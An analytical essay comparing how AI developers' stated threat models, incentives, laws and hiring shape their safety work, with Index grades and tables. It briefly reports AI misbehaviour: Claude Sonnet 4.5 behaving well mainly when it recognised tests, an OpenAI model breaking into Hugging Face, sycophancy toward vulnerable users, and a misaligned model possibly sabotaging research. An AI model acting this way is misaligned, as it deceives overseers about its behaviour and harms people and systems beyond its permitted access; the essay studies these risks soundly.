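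Google DeepMind's plan shows the same thing more clearly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how the company intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. They identify four kinds of risk and plan for two of them.

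| Risk | What happens | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm | Included |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | Included |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | Left out, because ordinary testing and safety engineering should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely |
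| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Left out, because many of these risks need their own solution, often new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily create |

Google DeepMind recognizes structural risks. Shah and colleagues describe them in the company's plan as a much bigger category than mistakes, and the company helps to fund outside research on harmful interactions between AI agents.

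OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* turns this into a general rule. OpenAI divides failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption, and aims to reduce each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". Because the rule includes how much a company can affect a risk, it can favor work on a risk the company expects to do less harm. Suppose a company expects structural risks to do 500 units of harm and misalignment to do 100. If a research team could prevent 1% of the structural harm (5 units) or 10% of the harm from misalignment (10 units), the company would assign it to misalignment. An outsider who judged the company's concerns by its spending would then wrongly conclude that it expected misalignment to do more harm.

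The other Western developers have explained themselves much less. The Future of Life Institute found no strategy for extreme risks at Meta, xAI or Mistral, though Meta has begun to engage with the subject. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer because many people can inspect them and because they keep power from concentrating in a few hands. This is a kind of threat model, in which the danger is a monopoly on AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. In its framework, xAI promises to shut a system down fully, if necessary, until the company has a more targeted response. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismissed them.

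If threat models explain the differences between portfolios, we would expect companies to work on the dangers they name, to change their work when their beliefs change, and to do similar work to companies with similar beliefs.

### Named dangers and actual work

Anthropic does well on this test. In its June 2026 policy proposal, it names biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research as catastrophic risks, and it is working on all four. It also trained deceptive models, as planned, and has used such models to challenge its own arguments that Claude is aligned.

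Anthropic makes firmer promises about some dangers than others. GovAI explains that for chemical and biological weapons, the company commits to specific protections, including classifiers and access controls. For high-stakes sabotage by a model, it commits to describing the model's abilities and how it monitors them. For automated AI research, it commits to pursuing the goals in its roadmap. These differences probably reflect what Anthropic knows how to do more than what it fears most. Anthropic acknowledges that its ideas for making society resilient to loss of control and automated research are less developed than its ideas for biology and cybersecurity.

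xAI is the clearest mismatch. Its framework covers loss of control, and its founder, Elon Musk, personally supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Yet the Institute found no public plan at xAI for monitoring or controlling its models during internal use, and no research on extreme risks. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index noted a gap between Musk's statements and the company's conduct. One possible explanation is that a company has no single set of beliefs. Its founder, its researchers and its product managers may disagree about the danger, and the portfolio reflects whoever controls the budget.

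Mistral's scepticism about severe risks fits its lack of published work on them. But the scepticism may not have come first, because a company that does little about a danger has a reason to play it down.

A company can look less concerned than it is if it keeps its safety work private. Z.ai, for example, has no published strategy for extreme risks, but it told the Institute that it has an internal one. It also reported formal procedures for managing the risks of scheming, cyberattacks and automated research when its own staff use its models. These include live monitoring and keeping records of all use for at least 30 days.

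The next table compares the nine companies in the Index across the five kinds of safety work. "Strong" means public evidence makes substantial work hard to doubt, and "weak" means the evidence is isolated or very general. "Absent" means there is little or no public evidence, though the company may still do some work of that kind.

| Developer | Alignment and interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Misuse safeguards | Trust and safety | Security |
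|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| OpenAI | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Google DeepMind | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Meta | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| xAI | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Alibaba Cloud | Weak | Absent | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Z.ai | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| DeepSeek | Absent | Absent | Weak | Weak | Absent |
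| Mistral | Absent | Absent | Weak | Weak | Absent |

These marks involve judgement. Meta's "weak" for alignment is the most debatable, because Meta has published few papers on extreme risks but has also published a detailed report on Muse Spark's behaviour. Google DeepMind is marked "weak" for misuse safeguards because it has disclosed little about them, but its actual safeguards could be as good as its rivals'.

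The evidence distinguishes companies that do a lot of safety work from those that do or disclose little, but it is much less useful for identifying different priorities among the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI have identical rows, and any difference between them would be in how much effort they give each kind of work, which neither discloses. Lists of teams don't reliably show this effort either. OpenAI's *Hello World*, which introduces its alignment research blog, describes alignment and safety research as the shared work of many teams, so counting only dedicated teams would miss some of it.

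The columns also correspond only loosely to dangers. One Index reviewer said that in the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, alignment arguably works "too well", because a model flatters a vulnerable user or obeys a malicious one. Research on flattery would appear in the same column whether the researcher was worried about lonely teenagers, future systems that deceive their overseers, or both.

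### When beliefs change

Some changes in safety work follow new evidence about a danger. In 2023, Anthropic described an optimistic scenario in which catastrophe was very unlikely, and listed deliberate misuse among its main risks. By 2026, Anthropic's models could find serious software flaws on a large scale. The company treated cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk and built classifiers against them. It also found coordinated attempts to use its models for espionage, which it gives as its reason for aiming to automate investigations into attacks. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Its *Research and releases* page now includes a framework for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, published with six initial reports.

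These cases support the inference better than a company's portfolio at a single point in time does, because the evidence of danger came before the new work. They don't prove it, though, because an embarrassing accident can push a company to act even if its staff already believed one was likely.

OpenAI also changed its approach because it changed its mind about how AI progresses, rather than about which harms to fear. It used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. It thought it could prepare only by treating existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need, and it at first withheld its GPT-2 language model over concerns about malicious use. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it releases models and learns from how people use them. The growth in OpenAI's work on deployed products does not necessarily mean that it worries less about misaligned AI, since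 the company says it changed its mind about how to learn to prevent that harm.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team provides the best test, because it explained in detail why it changed its approach. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, as a programmer might work out what an unfamiliar program does by studying its code. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this goal to work on problems where it could measure whether its methods helped.

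One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding networks in the company's Gemma Scope release. The team spent most of 2024 on them and improved their scores on technical measures, but didn't learn whether they were useful. When it tried them on practical tasks, the results were mixed. Its prediction that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data was mostly false. The features were good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

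Another reason was a success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising them and behaving well. Researchers there compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model was running, which made it less likely to treat a prompt as a test. With this change, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his team's decision, Neel Nanda (2025) pointed out that this crude method worked where pursuing near-complete understanding had not helped. He had already said in an earlier interview with Robert Wiblin that he considered the most ambitious version of interpretability probably dead.

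The team was worried about the same danger as before. Its main priority is still for AGI to go well, and one of its new goals is to stop future models from acting differently when they are being tested, which Anthropic had described in 2023 as a model playing along. The team changed its mind about which methods would work. It also wanted results soon because AGI might be only two to five years away, but it said quick feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away, so shorter forecasts do not fully explain the decision.

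A belief led Google DeepMind to do less reverse-engineering and more practical monitoring, but the company had not become less worried about hidden deception. A count of its papers might show the change, and could easily mislead a reader into concluding that the worry had faded.

### Similar beliefs, different work

Researchers who fear the same danger often disagree about what to do. On the discussion page for *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic of the interpretability team's announcement argued that great scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and that demanding practical results steers people away from the research that could solve misalignment. Another participant answered that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, which could reduce the risk substantially. A third had doubted for years that this kind of interpretability would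 work and thought the outcome was foreseeable. If these three people ran safety teams, they would choose very different portfolios even if they were equally worried about misalignment.

Companies can also share an expectation or concern about AI and act on it differently. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both expect AI to improve without large sudden jumps. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and leave the problems of far more powerful systems for later. OpenAI also sees gradual improvement as a reason to release each generation to the public. Anthropic shared OpenAI's concern about misaligned AI, but after it finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it initially kept the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the competition.

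Companies with different beliefs can also do similar work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all test their models for much the same dangers, although Meta's leadership long described its approach to safety in terms of openness. Google's stated concerns resemble Anthropic's more than Meta's, but because Google and Meta both own large platforms, both moderate enormous amounts of content.

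### What the Index grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026 grades the same companies on both everyday and extreme dangers.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
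| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | D- | D- | F | F | F |

No company has a better grade for existential safety than for current harms, and only xAI and Mistral have the same grade for both. A lower grade for existential safety doesn't necessarily show that a company puts less effort into it. If it did, Anthropic's B- for current harms and D+ for existential safety would mean that it cared more about everyday harms than about controlling advanced AI, and the same would be true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Likewise, Meta's D- and F don't necessarily show that it makes little effort on everyday harms and none on extreme ones.

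The current-harms grade depends mainly on results, not on commitments or processes. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues", citing a $375 million jury finding, and pointed to incidents with sexualised companion chatbots. A company can employ tens of thousands of people on safety and still get a bad grade if its products do a lot of harm.

The existential-safety grade is a somewhat better measure of effort, because two of its four indicators cover published research and support for outside researchers. But reviewers graded companies' readiness against an absolute standard, and even the leaders did badly. One reviewer judged Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Companies making very different amounts of effort can therefore receive an F. Meta and DeepSeek both did, although Meta had nine papers on extreme risks and a new section on loss of control in its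 framework, and DeepSeek had neither. Reviewers welcomed Meta's new interest in frontier risks, but it was not enough to raise the grade.

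## Explanations other than threat models

A company can work on a danger without considering it the most serious one. It may want to please customers or obey a law, or it may already employ people who do that kind of work. Eight such explanations could account for the differences between safety portfolios. Several can be true at once, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where one of them predicts something different from the threat-model explanation.

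Anthropic and Meta make a good test because they differ so much. Anthropic has published about five times as many papers on extreme risks, while Meta has had tens of thousands of people policing its social networks. Their leaders also describe the danger differently. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, writes in *The Future is for Everyone* that he finds it surprising that so much of the discussion among AI developers is "filled with doom", and he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety. If threat models explain the two companies' safety work, these beliefs are the main reason it differs.

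### Commercial usefulness and reputation

When Delaney and colleagues counted safety papers in 2024, they also asked what companies stood to gain from each kind of research. They considered how the research might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its models. They left out the values of leaders and staff, because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of research, and because companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

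Research on human feedback does well on all three counts, because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or help them commit crimes, and much more helpful. Building misaligned models on purpose does badly, because it could alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that learned of a flaw this way might be more likely to lose a negligence case.

Delaney and colleagues used this analysis to make tentative predictions about subjects on which companies had published little.

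| Subject | Prediction in 2024 | What companies have done since |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms of misalignment | Little growth, though Anthropic might continue | Anthropic has used such models to challenge its own safety arguments |
| Multi-agent safety | Little growth | Google DeepMind has helped to fund outside research |
| Safety by design | Little growth | The leading companies' plans still rely on today's training methods |
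| Control | Some growth, if outsiders showed that it was promising | Google DeepMind put it in its 2025 plan, and OpenAI named it among its teams and projects |
| Honesty | Some growth, because honest models are more useful | OpenAI tests whether a monitor can learn a model's intentions from its reasoning |
| Power-seeking | Some growth, once models became capable of it | Several companies test for scheming and sabotage |

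The predictions have held up fairly well, which suggests that incentives matter, though a company that feared misaligned AI would also have done more work on control and scheming as its models became more capable. The neglected subjects are better evidence of the role of incentives. Delaney and colleagues expected little work on multi-agent safety partly because it may be unclear who is to blame when several companies' systems interact badly. That gives a company less reason to do the research, however much harm the interaction could cause.

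Anthropic's continued work on misaligned models counts against the commercial explanation. Delaney and colleagues also thought Anthropic's many interpretability papers might reflect its own values and history rather than incentives all companies share. Meta's record counts against the explanation too, because Meta also needs useful chatbots and a better reputation, yet it has published far less about extreme risks.

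### Anthropic's commercial case for safety

A reputation for safety may be worth more to Anthropic because it relies on business customers. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that they brought in 80% of its revenue, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited its lead over rivals largely to its early focus on businesses. Meta, by contrast, makes nearly all its money from advertising. Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability" and that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies.

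Anthropic makes a related case to investors in its S-1 filing of October 2026. On the cover, it describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It later presents misaligned AI as a danger to its business as well as to humanity. Nolan quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude writes much of its code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

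A shareholder who cared only about profit would therefore have a reason to support alignment research. Since Anthropic's beliefs and interests both favour this research, outsiders can't tell from the research alone which motivates it.

Cases where Anthropic's principles cost it money are more informative. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases. It also warned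 of "political backlash" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some business for a principle. But the principle was about what a government may do with Anthropic's models, and the company might not accept a similar loss for alignment research. Data retention is a smaller example, but closer to its safety portfolio. Anthropic needs records of conversations to detect misuse, and many customers would prefer that it keep none. Mowshowitz mentions problems over data retention on Fable among the reasons the company struggled in the third quarter.

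The filing also contains evidence that commercial interest limits what Anthropic will do for safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Yet Anthropic considers automated AI research a catastrophic risk. It also dropped its pledge to pause alone, partly because of competition. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Perhaps Anthropic's beliefs influence which safety work it chooses, while competition limits how much it will sacrifice for that work.

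If Anthropic lost business customers to a rival with weaker safeguards but still devoted the same share of its computing power to safety research, commercial interest would be a poor explanation for that research.

### Products and users

A company that runs a social network or a popular chatbot encounters harms that a company selling to businesses rarely sees. If products determine safety work, a company's safety work should change when it launches something new, even if its leaders' beliefs stay the same.

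The companies' different users and customers explain much of the difference in their trust and safety work, even if the companies agree about which dangers matter most. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, and most of its revenue comes from businesses, so it has had little need for parental controls. Meta has hundreds of millions of teenagers and potential scam victims to protect.

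It may also explain why Meta has become more interested in loss of control. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go Rogue* describes an extensive effort to make the agent safe before release. Zuckerberg has said such agents will soon help people with their health, relationships and finances. If an agent that can spend a customer's money ignores its instructions, that is an ordinary product fault as well as a possible catastrophe.

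But products can't explain why Anthropic began, because it had a safety team before it had anything to sell (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Meta's framework also covers more than its consumer products, since it includes the danger that staff could lose the ability to judge a model before release. An outside evaluator could check how Meta monitors models that only its employees use. If Meta monitors those models as closely as it monitors Hatch, it is probably worried about more than its customers.

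Companies exposed to a harm don't always research it, either. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial reasons not to study or publicise the harm their products do. They say companies' occasional disclosures concentrate on malicious users and neglect harm from ordinary, profitable use. They also point out that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude without revealing their identities, covered users of the Claude app but not businesses that connect to Anthropic's models directly. Those businesses were an important part of Anthropic's market, so a company that simply studied its main products would have included them.

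### Law and litigation

Laws can push companies with different beliefs towards the same safety work, though each law favours a different kind. METR quotes the relevant parts of California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) describes New York's requirements and compares them with California's.

| Rules | Main requirement | Work this encourages |
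|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk; report critical incidents within 15 days | Dangerous-capability evaluation, documentation |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Monitoring and a fast response to incidents |
| EU code of practice | Define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not reached | Measurement, and planning for more capable models |
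| Chinese rules | Keep a model's answers within content limits and pass set tests | Filters, classifiers and test questions |

If the law explains a company's work, the work should begin around the time a rule takes effect and match the dangers the rule covers. Meta's framework fits this pattern well. In December 2025, METR listed it as covering only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. SB 53 took effect the next month, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. In April, Meta announced a new section on loss of control.

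Signing the EU code may also help explain which companies test for manipulation. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. Anthropic and Google signed it, and both test for manipulation, although Anthropic's own framework leaves it out. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025 and reported no manipulation tests for Muse Spark. Meta has obvious reasons to worry about manipulation because it owns Facebook and Instagram, so neither its products nor a plausible threat model explains the gap. OpenAI is an exception, since it signed the code but reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5.

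The law explains much less about how the field began. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, two years before California's SB 53 became law. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and regulators later made similar policies compulsory. The rules therefore partly reflect concerns some companies already had. SB 53 also cannot explain why Anthropic publishes so much more alignment research than Meta, since it applies to both companies.

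Lawsuits have mostly affected trust and safety, especially at Meta, which has had to change how it treats teenagers. If Meta extends the protections in its agreement with American states to teenagers in countries where no court or law requires them, legal pressure is not the whole explanation.

### Open or closed weights

A developer that releases a model's weights can't monitor the people who download it or make them keep its classifiers. If the choice to release weights explains how developers divide their safety work, a company that stops releasing its weights should soon spend more on monitoring and security.

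Meta made that change in April 2026. *Life After Llama* describes the company's move to a closed model, Muse Spark, as a pivot away from its leading role in American open-weight AI. Meta protected the model with outer safeguards. Its stated philosophy had changed less, and in the framework released with the model it still wrote of "putting this power in people's hands". So Meta probably added at least some of the new safeguards because of how it sold the model, rather than because its view of the danger had changed.

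The effect of this change is hard to isolate, though, because Meta also had new AI leadership, new products and new legal duties. Meta may have closed the weights for commercial reasons, since *Life After Llama* says the company was positioning itself to compete for business customers. Closed weights also do not explain why Meta reported on Muse Spark's honesty and scheming in such detail, because these traits matter at least as much in an open model, which nobody can withdraw after release.

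Anthropic has always kept the weights of its main models closed, so its safety work can't be compared before and after a change in release policy. Meta could provide a better comparison by releasing the weights of a later Muse model. It would then have to change its safeguards against misuse. If it kept testing for loss of control just as thoroughly, something other than closed weights would explain that testing.

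### Founders, hiring and research taste

Researchers often work on what they already know and find interesting, so a company's founders and the people they hire can influence its portfolio for years.

Anthropic is the clearest example. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Former employees told Nolan that personal conflicts also played a part. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. One founder, Chris Olah, had worked on interpretability at both Google and OpenAI, which probably helps explain why Anthropic made it a speciality.

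Researchers' tastes are hard to separate from their beliefs about the danger, because people who fear misaligned AI tend to join companies that work on it. Cases where a researcher changes companies can help tell the two apart. Delaney and colleagues record that after OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in 2024, Jan Leike announced that he would continue his work on using AI for safety research at Anthropic. That research agenda moved with him, which could have happened without either company changing its view of the danger.

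Anthropic's growth is another test of whether hiring determines a developer's research. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and people who know it told Nolan that it has sometimes struggled to preserve its safety culture. If hiring determines its mix of research, the mix should drift as people with other interests arrive, but it may stay the same if the founders matter more. The founders will keep a great deal of influence even as the staff changes, because Anthropic has given a company they own 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, although a separate trust can generally choose most of the board.

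The founders' beliefs could also have led to a different company, however. Some safety researchers now regard Anthropic as a threat because it continues to build more powerful models. One of them, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September and joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. Coxon and the founders both fear advanced AI, but they disagree about whether building it carefully is better than not building it.

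Meta's leaders seem less united in their view of the danger. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that humanity could hardly keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds ever better AI without limits. He also rejected a "handover" of society to AI, according to Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026). He was responding to an Anthropic employee's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. Wang's warning is much closer to Amodei's concern than Zuckerberg's essay is.

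Wang joined Meta in 2025, before it added loss of control to its framework. His arrival may explain that change, but his public warning came seven months after the change, so the warning can't show that his fear came first. The case for a change of belief would be much stronger if internal documents from 2025 showed that Wang's team asked for work on loss of control before lawyers or product managers did.

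### Inherited departments

Established companies often continue the work of their existing departments, such as security at Google and moderation at Meta. Anthropic started with a safety research team and had to build its other teams.

This helps explain why total spending is a poor guide to what a company believes today. Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on moderation and then adds a $100 million team to study loss of control. Moderation still accounts for 98% of the total, but the whole increase has gone to loss of control. Someone who looked only at the total would miss the change in priorities.

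Old departments may also influence how a company describes new dangers, as with the large-scale scams in Meta's framework. But Meta did not simply reassign moderators to assess its Muse models. It credits its July 2026 report to the preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team at its new Superintelligence Labs and to an AI security team. Meta has also reduced some of its searches for harmful posts and plans to use fewer outside moderators, so its old departments can change too.

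New spending would help to show whether a developer's safety work reflects the staff it already has or its beliefs about AI risk. If Meta moved most of the money it saves on moderation into research on loss of control, the makeup of its existing staff could not explain the choice. If it spent the money on new AI products, existing staff and commercial interest would both look more important than a growing fear of AI.

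### Methods that others publish

Safety research can benefit companies that did not pay for it. Once a university or a competitor publishes a good test, everyone else can use it. A company that joins the field late might therefore publish little original research but still protect its models reasonably well.

Meta also uses safety tests developed by others. It tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which researchers at the University of Maryland developed with the data company Scale AI, according to University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Meta has close ties to Scale AI, which Wang founded and in which Meta owns a large share. Meta also brought in Apollo Research to study scheming. Its nine papers on extreme risks may therefore make it look less prepared than it is. Anthropic has published more such papers, but some of them describe tools that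 help its competitors.

Developers can't borrow all of their safety work from other companies. Anthropic shares its auditing tools but keeps its misuse classifiers private, so Meta has to build its own classifiers. Some methods also take a lot of work to adapt to another company's model, and the staff who adapt them may never publish a paper about it.

Under this explanation, Meta could fear misaligned AI as much as Anthropic does. It would be sensible for a worried company with limited time to use the best available test rather than invent another. But it would also need to work on problems that had no published solution. If Meta did little about those problems, or stopped improving its tests whenever outside researchers stopped improving theirs, it would be hard to argue that it was equally worried. Anthropic's decision to pay for early research suggests that it did not want to wait for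 others, although that research also helped it recruit.

### Publication policy

Companies choose what to publish, so two companies can do similar work and look very different from outside. If this explains the gap between Anthropic and Meta, someone who could examine both companies from the inside would find a smaller one.

Publication may exaggerate Anthropic's emphasis on long-term research and hide some of what Meta does about everyday harms. Anthropic gains from publishing interpretability research because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, impressive results help attract technical staff. A company gains much less from publishing evidence that its own products harm people. Strauss and colleagues warn that detailed data on products in use could expose companies to legal liability. Meta has far more such products than Anthropic, and it did not disclose how often Muse Spark broke its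 content rules.

Secrecy can't explain the whole difference. Meta's moderation workforce was many times larger than Anthropic's entire staff is now, and Anthropic could not have hidden an operation of that size. It is more plausible that Meta has unpublished alignment research, since a few dozen people could do a lot of it without attracting attention.

SB 53 makes this harder to judge because it requires companies to publish a framework. Meta may have begun working on loss of control in 2026, or the law may have led it to describe work already under way. Evaluators with access to Meta's project records could find out when the work started and how many people did it. METR now has roughly this kind of access at Anthropic, and similar access at Meta would allow a comparison that did not depend on what either company wanted to publish.
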